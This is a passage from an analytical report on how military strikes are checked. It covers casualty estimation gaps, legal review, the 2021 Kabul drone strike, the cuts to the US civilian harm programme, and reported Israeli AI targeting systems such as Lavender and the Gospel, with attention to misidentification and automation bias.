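Suppose 60 people from displaced families are sleeping in the warehouse. Nobody has seen them, because the imagery is 140 days old and they arrived last month.

The night estimate is still 10. Analysts count civilians in the buildings around a target, but they count civilians inside it only if they know or suspect that some are there. The package describes the warehouse as an arms store with no civilian use, so the worksheet has no line for the building. In fact, 60 civilians are at risk in the warehouse alone, six times the whole estimate.

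Even a partial warning might not help much. If a reviewer suspected some civilian use and had the warehouse treated as dual-use, the analyst would give it a line with a casualty factor of 1.0. But without a head count, the density would come from the table's entry for warehouses, where few people normally spend the night. With 20,000 square feet and a hypothetical density of 0.2 people per 1,000, the extra line would add 4 casualties. The table's figures apply only to buildings in normal use, and in a war many are not. The analyst would enter all 60 people, bringing the total to 70, only if someone discovered the families.

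A low estimate of civilian harm does not show that the target was identified correctly, because the estimate relies on the target package's account of what is in the building. If that account is wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are frank about the exclusions. The main ones are:

- people and vehicles passing through whose presence nobody can reasonably predict
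- weapons that malfunction, and crews who change the delivery on their own judgement
- secondary explosions, such as those from stored weapons or fuel.

The last exclusion, secondary explosions, matters for the warehouse because it is being targeted for the arms believed to be inside. If the analysts are right about the arms, the bomb may set them off, and the blast could reach well beyond 75 metres. The estimate is therefore most likely to hold if the building contains no arms, in which case it may not be a lawful target. The Joint Chiefs tell commanders to remain aware of the additional risk, since nobody can predict it consistently. A reviewer can at least insist that the package mention it.

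The 2015 rules require no formal estimate for guns and rockets up to 105 millimetres in calibre that aircraft fire directly at a target, because the danger comes mainly from where the rounds land and less from the size of each explosion. This exemption covers the kind of guns on the gunship that attacked the Kunduz hospital. The crew of such an aircraft may fire without anyone having drawn a hazard area, but the legal duties of distinction and proportionality still apply.

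When time is short, an aircrew or a controller on the ground can make a "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method. They want a certified analyst in the approval chain and do not normally allow Level 4 analysis in these estimates.

Several of these gaps occurred together in a strike in Mosul in March 2017. Two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building were firing near Iraqi troops, and a US aircraft dropped a guided bomb on them. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily, citing documents released by Central Command, reports that bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Planners made no informal estimate just before the strike. The snipers were an immediate threat to troops within 65 metres of the building, and earlier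 observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside.

The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, found that the general who approved the strike did not know about the civilians and would not have approved it if he had. John Emery, a scholar who has written about damage-estimation software, called the strike negligent and argued that the planners had assumed away a foreseeable danger in a crowded city.

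In both accounts, the missing fact is the number of people in the building. A formal estimate would probably not have supplied it, for the same reason that it misses the families in the warehouse. A two-day gap in video would not have triggered the 90-day imagery rule either. On weapon choice, the strike cell's director said the cell usually saved its low-damage bombs for strikes on Category I places such as schools and hospitals. An ordinary building could therefore be hit with a more destructive weapon even when it sheltered more people than one of those places.

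### Do the estimates match what happens?

Engineers can test the radii, which are based on weapons tests, combat observations and physical models. The estimated number of people in a building is harder to verify, because someone has to find out after the strike how many were inside.

A 2010 study for the Joint Staff recommended checking the estimates against real outcomes. Larry Lewis, one of its authors, repeated the call in a 2018 follow-up, when he was at the research organisation CNA. According to the follow-up, as quoted by Defense Daily, the process "has never been calibrated with real world data". Lewis said strikes on buildings regularly caused casualties that nobody had anticipated during approval. He added that calibration might show some estimates to be too high, in which case commanders could safely approve strikes they now reject.

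The Pentagon defended its process as rigorous and said it routinely updated the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. In 2021 a spokesman told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to produce statistics isolating the effect of one software tool, because civilian casualties depend on so many factors, including the enemy's conduct. Lewis strongly disagreed with the spokesman.

The Pentagon has a point that a tool's effect is hard to isolate, since that would require comparing similar strikes with and without it. Checking calibration is simpler, because investigators could sample the strikes for which analysts predicted no casualties and count how many civilians were hurt. That requires good records and people who visit the site or talk to witnesses, which seem to be the system's weakest points. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who now advises the Dutch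 organisation PAX, said that the military had stopped making ground investigations in 2015 and that UN teams had managed them in dangerous places. He also recalled using old census figures to estimate casualties in Iraq in 2003.

Strikes can cause unanticipated casualties even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose commanders consider 100 strikes, each of which would cause 3 casualties. Analysts estimate 0 for half of them and 6 for the other half, so the average estimate is correct. If commanders approve only the strikes with an estimate of 0, those 50 strikes cause 150 casualties that nobody expected. Choosing strikes because their estimates are low also selects the cases where analysts have missed something. Forces should therefore check accuracy on the approved strikes in particular, and reviewers should examine a low estimate more closely than seems necessary.

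### The dispute over the casualty threshold

The casualty threshold began as a way to let strikes go ahead. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that it grew out of a missed chance to strike the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A drone had found him, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people near him might have been civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on casualty limits in advance, so that a commander could answer such objections by showing that the expected casualties were within the limit.

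The limit was 30 in the 2003 Iraq war. For much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. It also varied with the target's importance. Gersten gave 30 for Osama bin Laden and zero as typical for a low-level commander.

In 2018 the Pentagon removed the threshold from its doctrine. A Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus (2021) dates that year's edition of the instruction to 9 April. A spokesman told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". Garlasco partly agreed, saying a limit was of little use if nobody could trust the estimates. He preferred a broader programme of training, casualty tracking and investigation. David Deptula, a retired general, objected to the zero limit in particular. He thought it went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, which gave Islamic State more time to commit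 atrocities.

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended thresholds because they force commanders to discuss how much harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better when the limit is lower. That is plausible, but the comparison is difficult because the rules became looser while the coalition was fighting for Mosul, a large, crowded city where more civilians would probably have died under any limit.

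Garlasco's argument is weaker than it seems. If the estimates are unreliable, they are also an unreliable basis for judging proportionality, and removing the threshold does not improve them. Even if the estimates are often wrong, it makes sense for someone more senior to review strikes with an estimate of 15 if they usually turn out worse than strikes with an estimate of 2.

The senior person may not review the request critically. Gersten remembered waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request a limit of 15, and said that Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. If that memory is accurate, the extra approval was close to a formality. It may still have discouraged some weak requests, since an officer had to wake a general to make them.

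Whether a strike is lawful depends on the target's military value as well as the number of civilians harmed, so a threshold is not a legal limit. Injuring two civilians to hit a target of little value can be unlawful, even though injuring twenty to hit a very valuable one can be lawful. A threshold can also encourage people to treat every strike below it as acceptable, a danger also discussed in reporting on limits in Gaza, which is covered later.

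US targeting doctrine from 2018 still requires referral to higher command when the expected harm exceeds regional criteria, even though the casualty threshold has been removed. The current instruction is not known to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how those criteria work without a threshold. The Joint Targeting School still teaches analysts to estimate casualties, and its three-hour lesson on this step, Level 5, is its longest.

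### The estimate as a critic

Collateral damage estimation has most of the features of a good critic. The analyst checks a proposal made by others against written standards that targeting staff with access can consult, and leaves the decision to the commander. The analyst's objection is specific enough to act on. For example, it might state that an apartment block is 60 metres from the target and the hazard area extends 75 metres.

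The analyst also helps redesign the attack, which most critics do not do. If a smaller weapon with a radius of 55 metres could still destroy the arms, the block would fall outside the hazard area and the Level 4 result would be "low". This help with redesign is probably the method's greatest benefit to civilians. It applies the legal duty to take precautions and gives the commander a third choice besides striking as planned and not striking.

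But the people looking for an acceptable version of the attack also judge whether it is acceptable, and they can stop at the first "low". They may get that result from a favourable assumption. If the result depends on the block being made of reinforced concrete, someone should ask how the analyst knows that. If a wall is supposed to shield the block, the casualty count leaves the block out altogether, so someone should check the wall closely. An independent reviewer should see the versions that came out "high" as well as the one that passed, and the assumption that made the difference.

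The Joint Chiefs of Staff also limit the method's authority, stating that it should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires on a legal military target". This is reasonable because the numbers are rough, but a commander could misread it as permission to disregard a high estimate once the target is lawful. The duty of proportionality still applies, and the estimate is usually the main evidence of how large the civilian harm will be.

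## Reviewing the law and challenging the identification

Once the damage estimate is in the warehouse package, a military lawyer reviews the proposed attack and advises the commander. The lawyer's questions follow the precautions that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to take. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. American lawyers work mainly from the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, revised in July 2023, which contains similar duties.

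### The lawyer's questions

The lawyer first asks whether the warehouse meets the definition of a military objective. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a warehouse usually qualifies only through its use. Even if the warehouse holds arms, attacking it may offer no definite military advantage, for example if the front has moved 200 kilometres and the enemy has abandoned a few crates of old ammunition there. In that case, the package may fail the legal test even though it is right about the arms.

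The lawyer then reviews the evidence, because Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Suppose the package includes an image of men unloading crates, an intercepted call about "the goods in the warehouse" and a report from an informant who says the goods are rockets. The image cannot show what is inside the crates. The call is at best evidence of what the speaker believed, and the informant may have a grudge against the owner. The lawyer should also ask whether the three sources are independent. If the imagery analyst labelled the crates as rockets because of the informant's report, the package counts that report twice.

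A commander may also misread the wording of the intelligence. Under the US intelligence agencies' common standard, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 80%. If a force attacked 100 buildings that analysts had correctly judged to be 80% likely to be arms stores, about 20 would be something else. "High confidence" separately describes how good the analysts think their evidence and reasoning are. They can have high confidence that something is merely likely, and a busy commander may hear only "high confidence".

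If the lawyer is still in doubt, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that a person is a civilian, and that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not in military use. Earlier editions of the US manual said that customary law contained no such presumption. Since the 2023 revision, the manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

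The revision puts the burden on those who want to attack, but it sets no percentage. A package with no evidence of military use now clearly fails, but one with a single old image and one informant might pass or fail, depending on how strongly the lawyer thinks information must point to military use before it "indicates" that use. In its 1987 commentary on the protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross took the stricter view that those planning an attack must ask for more information even if the doubt is slight. The commentary does not bind governments, but its advice is practical, because the lawyer need not decide whether 70% is enough if a drone could look at the warehouse tomorrow.

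The lawyer then considers whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the strike's military value. The casualty estimate covers the harm, but the lawyer should also look for a concrete statement of the value. The commander can weigh a statement such as "destroys the rockets intended for next week's attack on the bridge" more easily than "degrades enemy logistics", which would fit almost any building. If the building holds displaced families instead of rockets, both the casualty estimate and the stated military value are wrong.

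Next, the lawyer asks whether the force has taken all feasible precautions, meaning those that are practicable in the circumstances. For example, the lawyer asks whether a drone could watch the warehouse for two nights, which might reveal the 60 people sleeping there. The lawyer also asks whether destroying another arms store would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians. Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the less dangerous target when there is such a choice. The planners would have a reason not to give a warning, because the enemy could use it to move the rockets, but they should state that reason.

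The last question is who may approve the strike. Senior leaders use the rules of engagement and other orders to set out which decisions each commander can make. An officer may therefore lack the authority to attack a target even if it is lawful.

The lawyer can advise that the strike would be lawful, object to it, or say what would have to change. The commander then decides and is responsible for the decision. A lawyer whose objection is overruled can raise the matter with the lawyer at the next higher headquarters, but normally cannot veto the strike. Advising that a strike would be lawful is not the same as recommending it, since a commander may have good reasons not to attack a lawful target.

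### When a target goes to Washington

Some targets need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. In the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell regional commanders to classify a target as "sensitive" when the likely civilian harm, political consequences or other serious effects exceed limits set for the operation. The commanders then seek the higher approval through the Sensitive Target Approval and Review process.

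Every target whose casualty estimate exceeds the threshold is sensitive, but a target with an estimate of zero can also be sensitive, for example if the blast might cross an unfenced border or the strike might release a chemical plume. The 2024 version may define the category differently.

None of these triggers depends on how strong the identification is. If the warehouse stood alone in a field and the only evidence of arms was the informant's word, the collateral damage estimate and political sensitivity would both be low, so the package would stay with the local commander. A well-documented arms store beside a hospital would go to Washington. Senior officials therefore mostly review strikes that the staff already know are dangerous, and rarely see those that are dangerous because the staff are wrong about the target.

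The Daily Herald reported that Hegseth, who became Secretary of Defense in January 2025, let commanders authorise strikes without higher-level approval. This reversed Biden administration restrictions that some military leaders had found slow and bureaucratic. Faster approval helps when a target is about to move, but it also means fewer people outside the command see the package before the strike.

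### Who checks what the target is?

In a footnote to the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification, although the instruction is mainly about measuring distances and counting the people around a target. They cite "operational feedback" for this but give no figures.

The same instruction defines positive identification by its methods, such as recognising a target by sight, by its electronic emissions or, for a person, by biometric data. Staff identify the target while developing it and again before the attack. Each combatant command sets its own procedures and requirements, so there is no single US standard for how sure staff must be.

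The damage analyst only confirms that someone has made the identification and does not have to look at the crates again. The lawyer has more freedom to question the evidence, but is usually not trained to read imagery and may have only minutes to review the package. The legal standard also depends on what the decision-maker could reasonably know at the time. A lawyer can correctly advise that attacking an arms store would be lawful even if the building turns out not to be one.

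The commander may then see three apparent reassurances that all depend on the analysts' claim about what the target is: the analysts have identified it, the lawyer does not object and the collateral damage estimate is low. If analysts misidentify one building in ten, and the lawyer and the damage analyst both accept the identification, the error rate after all three reviews is still one in ten.

### Checks aimed at the identification

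Vetting is the main formal check on the identification, but each intelligence agency votes only within its own discipline. The imagery agency could agree that the picture shows crates, and the National Security Agency could agree that someone mentioned "goods". Both would be right, but the conclusion that the crates contain rockets could still be wrong, so someone has to examine the whole argument as well as its parts.

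Having a second analyst read the same imagery takes fewer resources. Ideally, the second analyst doesn't know what the first one concluded. If the second analyst reports "men unloading crates, contents unknown", the reviewer learns that the first analyst's label, "rockets", came from something other than the imagery. If that label is still on the image, the second reading is much less useful, because the label influences what the second analyst sees. A second reading can expose an overconfident interpretation, but it cannot supply information the image lacks, such as what is under a roof.

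The problem is partly psychological. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, wrote in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that analysts tend to either fully accept or fully reject evidence of uncertain reliability, because carrying a 60% probability through a chain of reasoning is difficult. They also give too little weight to missing evidence. People who have settled on an explanation tend to look for support for it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Knowing about these habits does little to stop them, so a procedure that makes someone argue the other side should help more than teaching analysts about bias.

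A red team challenges the identification. US military intelligence doctrine, as quoted by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026), defines a red team as an ad hoc group with an independent capability to explore alternatives, including from the perspective of adversaries and others. For the warehouse, its members would build the best innocent explanation of the same evidence. The crates might contain food aid, and "the goods" might be flour. They would then name an observation that would distinguish the two explanations, such as whether armed guards are present at night or whether families collect parcels in the morning.

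A red team helps only if it sees the original imagery and intercepts. If it reads only the package, it can question the logic but not the facts. Its members also need a way to reach the commander before the strike. The CIA officer who doubted the Belgrade target did not have the job of challenging it, and had no reliable way to reach anyone who could stop the attack. Commanders will soon stop listening to a red team that objects to everything, so it should say which objections would change its view of the target and which are minor.

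### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the last days of the evacuation from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US-based aid organisation.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. US forces followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. They thought his stops and passengers were part of preparations for a bombing, and mistook the containers of water he loaded for explosives.

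The Pentagon at first defended the strike. It acknowledged the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published an investigation into Ahmadi's movements on the day of the strike. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the case and announced in November that he had found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the strike, although Said thought the child would have been easy to miss in real time.

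Said recommended that strike cells, the teams that run such attacks, adopt procedures against confirmation bias. He suggested giving someone in the room the job of challenging the team's assumptions. He also recommended sharing information better during a mission and reviewing how teams check for civilians before a strike.

A challenger probably would not have helped much two minutes before the strike, because the team believed it was about to stop a bombing. But the surveillance lasted eight hours, and in that time someone could have asked what an aid worker's day would look like from above, and which of the driver's movements would not fit that explanation. Almost all of them fit it. The challenger could also have asked how many white Corollas there were in Kabul, since that detail was very weak evidence about any one car.

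Critics objected that nobody was punished, and that a finding of honest error does little for the families. The legal finding is more instructive for designing checks. Said's review could find the strike lawful because the people involved believed the car was a bomb. Asking whether it was lawful to attack a car bomb would not have saved Ahmadi's family unless someone also asked whether the car was one.

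### The civilian harm programme

In January 2022, two months after Said announced his findings, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. The Department of Defense published it that August as the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*. It contains 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the department planned to complete by the end of September 2025. A department-wide instruction followed in December 2023, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a more detailed one in July 2024.

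Much of the plan concerns what happens after a strike, including how to investigate and record civilian casualties and how to respond to them. Several parts, however, applied directly to the people who select and check targets:

- Commands were to use red teams to avoid mistaken identifications. Red teaming was to be independent and continuous, and at times a deliberate step in the targeting cycle.
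- New civilian environment teams were to tell commanders how people lived around potential targets.
- Staff were to receive training on cognitive bias.
- The Joint Staff was to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty.
- Commands were to have a process for applying lessons from earlier incidents.

A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required by law, was to support the commands with training, research and data.

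The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found progress by February 2025. The Army had reopened a red-team school, which ran its first course in autumn 2023. Joint Special Operations Command had written its own training on bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. The Defense Intelligence Agency had become the designated producer of analysis on the civilian environment. But the commands' own intelligence products did not yet include knowledge of that environment, and the department had not created career paths for the specialists who would supply it.

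The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General and the Joint Staff disagreed over the standard for certainty. The Joint Staff had copied a common set of confidence terms from its intelligence doctrine into its other publications. The Inspector General judged this inadequate because doctrine is advice that nobody has to follow, and because the Joint Staff had not defined how much confidence a commander needs for positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked it only to standardise the terms, not to issue a binding order or set a standard for positive identification. On the wording it quotes from the plan, the Joint Staff has a fair case. But the required level of confidence is still undefined, so two commands can both call the warehouse a "likely" arms store while only one treats that as enough to attack. The Inspector General's companion advisory, *The DoD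 Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, is classified, so outsiders cannot see what it proposes.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army's leadership each proposed shrinking or abolishing the center. The Army also wanted to cancel the plan and the 2023 instruction. In March, Ismay and Khan of the New York Times reported that officials had told staff at the policy office and the center that both would close. In May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center.

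The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (2026) reported that its staff fell from about 40, including contractors, in January 2025 to nine by the end of the fiscal year. The Intercept (2026) found that the center still had nine staff in July 2026. It also reported that the Pentagon had scrapped a database of civilian harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

Staffing across the whole programme fell from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, but had only one when the United States began attacking Iran in 2026. The Army stopped paying for red team instructors. The Joint Staff said their course had fallen below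 a funding threshold and that it was exploring replacement training with the University at Albany.

As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on the February 2025 proposals. The 2023 instruction therefore still applied, but many of the people and tools meant to carry it out were gone.

#### The case for cutting

The Army's acting secretary argued, with some justification, that the programme was redundant. Legal review, no-strike lists and damage estimates all existed before 2022, and the law of war already required commanders to take precautions. A separate staff can also give everyone else an excuse to treat preventing civilian harm as that staff's job.

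Hegseth objected more broadly, describing the existing rules of engagement as "politically correct and overbearing". Officials told ProPublica that he considered the focus on civilians out of step with "maximum lethality". A less political argument is that each additional reviewer takes time, and a delay can let an enemy attack go ahead or expose friendly troops.

Critics could also fault the programme's management. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the programme's steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan appeared. The Joint Staff disputed this. In user tests, the new data system was still unusable. Most commands had not recently carried out strikes, so some of the new specialists probably had few real targets to review. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits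 federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures to judge the plan's effect. The Pentagon refused, so the programme's supporters had little evidence of how many lives it had saved.

#### The case against

The strongest support for the programme came from the military. In early 2025 Hegseth offered senior commanders three options: cut the staff by 65%, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. ProPublica reported that nine chose the first. Two others, responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations, rejected all three and asked to keep the full programme. The nine commanders' choice is limited evidence of support because the 65% cut was the mildest option, but it does show that none of them thought the work worthless.

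Central Command's leaders warned that cuts to the programme would increase the risk of misidentifying targets and reduce what the command knew about the battlefield. Other commands and the Joint Staff told the inspector general that misidentification wastes munitions and takes staff away from their normal duties. On this view, protecting civilians and hitting the enemy depend on the same knowledge, since a bomb dropped on the wrong building also misses the intended target. Before the cuts, the programme cost an estimated $80 million a year, which is cheap by military standards.

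Opponents of the cuts also point to later casualties. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, counted 153 civilians killed in the US air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025, most of them in two strikes, and the Pentagon confirmed the toll in its annual report. The timing suggests the cuts may have contributed, but the number of deaths also depends on how many strikes a force carries out and where. Nobody has shown publicly that a specialist who lost a job would have stopped either of those two strikes.

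The Army's redundancy argument is persuasive for some of the programme's work, but not for challenging identifications. The older checks mostly don't test the identification, except for vetting, which commanders can skip. According to ProPublica, the programme's staff sometimes acted as a red team and pushed back on proposed strikes. No other check obviously duplicated that work. A narrower reform could have cut the data system and the committee but kept the staff who challenged strikes.

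Sources disagree on whether the cuts broke the law. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* presents the inspector general's findings as proof of violations, but the inspector general found only that the department "may not comply" with the policy that federal law requires it to have. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the Pentagon had appointed the senior official required by law and that the center still had full-time staff. His reply addresses whether the center exists, but not whether nine people can perform the duties Congress gave it.

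In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. This is close to the option nine commanders had chosen a year earlier. The regional commands could rebuild their teams, and the center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. No public decision on the proposal is known. In September, Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States was sending no delegation when an international group it had helped to found met at NATO headquarters.

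The proposal may do less for target identification than its size suggests. According to ProPublica, Colby's memo justified the 70 posts by the need to investigate civilian harm, report to Congress and pay those harmed, all of which happens after a strike. Whether anyone would again challenge targets before a strike depends on what the commands ask their new staff to do.

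## When software proposes the targets and people check them

In the warehouse example so far, an analyst has proposed the target and other people have checked it. Software can now propose targets. A program searches the data on a whole district, marks the buildings that resemble known arms stores and passes them to an analyst, who has to work out which ones are wrong. Armies that use such programs say that people still review every target. Most of the later checks remain, but analysts used to do much of the testing of an identification while they built the case for it.

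### The warehouse in both orders

In the older process, an informant reports arms at the warehouse, and an analyst looks for other evidence and writes down why the evidence points to an arms store. The reviewers, the damage analyst and the lawyer then examine the package.

In the newer sequence, engineers have trained a program on past arms stores, which tended to have night deliveries, guards and visitors whose phones were linked to known fighters. The program scores 400 large buildings in the district, and the warehouse ranks seventh with 83 out of 100. An analyst opens the entry, sees the score and the image, and confirms or rejects the target. If confirmed, the target goes through the other checks as before.

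The reasons for a target are harder to question when software proposes it. If an analyst built the package, a reviewer can telephone and ask why the crates must contain rockets, and the analyst may admit that only the informant said so. A program's score comes from a pattern across many features, which may be impossible to explain in those terms. The analyst who confirms the target can still write a justification, but it will explain why the analyst accepted the warehouse, which may differ from why the program scored it higher than the building next door.

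Software also produces more cases to check. An analyst who needs two days to build a package sends reviewers two or three a week. If 40 of the 400 buildings score high enough to count as possible targets, and a proper check takes two hours, a single run of the program creates two weeks of work for one analyst. The command can find more analysts, set most of the list aside or shorten the check.

The analyst also sees the software's conclusion before the image. After reading "suspected arms store, 83", an analyst is more likely to see men with crates as men with rockets. This is the same problem as the labelled image, except that every reviewer now starts from the label. The resulting tendency is automation bias, which Human Rights Watch (2024) describes as excessive trust in the output of digital tools that can persist even when other information contradicts it.

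Finally, the proposal and the later checks may use the same data. If software lists the warehouse because of phone records, and staff then use those records to estimate how many civilians are nearby, one error can affect both steps. Shared systems make this more likely. Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands an Israeli military software unit, said with approval in Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* that "everyone is holding the same system with the same data". Sharing data helps a pilot and a headquarters work together, but it makes mistakes harder to catch, as the shared databases in the Belgrade case showed.

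### Lavender

The most detailed public account of such a system is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the Israeli outlet Local Call. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023 and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. The Israeli army denies the central claims.

According to these officers, Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers trained it on data about known members. Human Rights Watch believes that the method was "positive unlabeled learning", in which a program uses some confirmed examples to search a much larger group of people, whose status nobody has confirmed, for those who resemble the examples.

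A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists features that could raise a person's rating in such a system. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Civilians also lose phones and flee their homes during a war, so the last two features become weaker evidence at the time the army most wants to use them.

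Before the war, an officer who wanted to target a person had to complete a process the army called incrimination. The officer cross-checked the evidence that the person was a senior member of the military wing, then found out where they lived and when they were at home. This was manageable for a few dozen commanders. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to target members of every rank, and the officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak.

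About two weeks into the war, by this account, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved the list for general use. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the program had marked someone. For junior suspects, they only had to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. An officer identified as B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He spent about 20 seconds on each target and listened to the person's voice to confirm that he was a man.

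B. also said that he did dozens of these checks a day. At about 20 seconds each, even 100 checks would take only about 33 minutes. He presumably had other work, but these figures suggest that the check was short mainly because the procedure required so little, rather than because he lacked time.

Testing a random sample was sensible, and several hundred cases are enough to estimate an error rate to within a few percentage points. But the result applied only to people above the threshold then in use. B. said that when officers ran short of targets they lowered the threshold, which brought in police and civil defence workers. Mistakes should be more common among people with lower scores, so the army would have needed a new sample each time it lowered the threshold. The sample also tested affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. The law does not permit an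 attack on a civilian employee of a Hamas-run ministry merely because of that job.

The check on the person's sex used information that the program apparently had not, but it could catch only a few of the errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 errors among 980 men, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The check would not catch these mistakes because the person using the phone was male.

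### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say a trained human analyst must always identify a target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. Their regulations do not allow technology to replace the analyst. In a statement quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, the IDF described Lavender as a tool for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

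The disagreement is partly about what kind of system Lavender is. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, because objections to one may not apply to the other. A database that collects everything known about a person belongs to the first kind, but officers are using it as the second, regardless of how the manual describes it, if it also ranks people by suspicion and they treat everyone above a certain score as a target.

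Both accounts could also be partly true, because the army's statement mainly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did under pressure. According to *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, much of the dispute depends on whether analysts did further work on each name before it went to the people who planned the strike. If they did, Lavender could have been a useful starting point.

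The officers were anonymous, but there were six of them, and even one who defended the practice said that checking each junior suspect was not worth the time. Human Rights Watch separately found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a very similar tool, though the organization could not document when or where the army used such tools in Gaza. There is therefore good evidence that the system existed and rated people. The claim that officers barely checked its results rests on serious testimony that outsiders cannot confirm, some of which concerns only the first weeks of the war.

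### The Gospel

The army's other well-known system, the Gospel, lists buildings and other structures. Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, says the system's targets include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. If that description is accurate, confirming that the program identified the right building would not make an attack on a power target lawful. The building would also have to be a military objective.

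The Jerusalem Post, citing an Israeli intelligence official, reports that the Gospel's recommendations enter the army's "target bank" only if they pass vetting by an analyst. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites media claims that the analyst merely confirms the target before it goes to the commander.

RUSI also notes that the Gospel's output reportedly includes the likely number of civilian casualties. This could help analysts see the danger to civilians from the start, but the proposal and one of the main checks on it would then come from the same system. If the program wrongly classed the warehouse as an arms store with nobody living in it, that error could also produce a low casualty estimate, and the two results would appear to support each other.

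### The casualty thresholds reported in Gaza

+972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior suspect. B. said the limit was 15 at first, fell to five and later rose again. On several occasions, the army reportedly authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in an attack on a battalion or brigade commander. Gersten said the US limit for an attack on a low-level commander was typically zero.

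Under the US threshold, a commander still had to judge whether a strike below the number was proportionate. The Israeli officers said nobody made this judgement for individual junior suspects, so the number became a general permission. Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer, told the Guardian, as Arab News reported, that fifteen civilian deaths might be proportionate in some attacks. But she said an army cannot set a number for a whole category of targets and assume every strike will be lawful. The Israeli army says it assesses the military advantage and the expected harm individually for each target.

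The reported casualty limits probably affected the number of civilian deaths more than Lavender's errors did. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, each containing one marked man and ten civilians, and everyone inside dies. If ten of the marked men are civilians marked by mistake, 1,010 civilians die. Perfect identity checks would have spared 110 of them by stopping ten strikes, while a limit of nine civilian deaths per strike would have stopped all 100.

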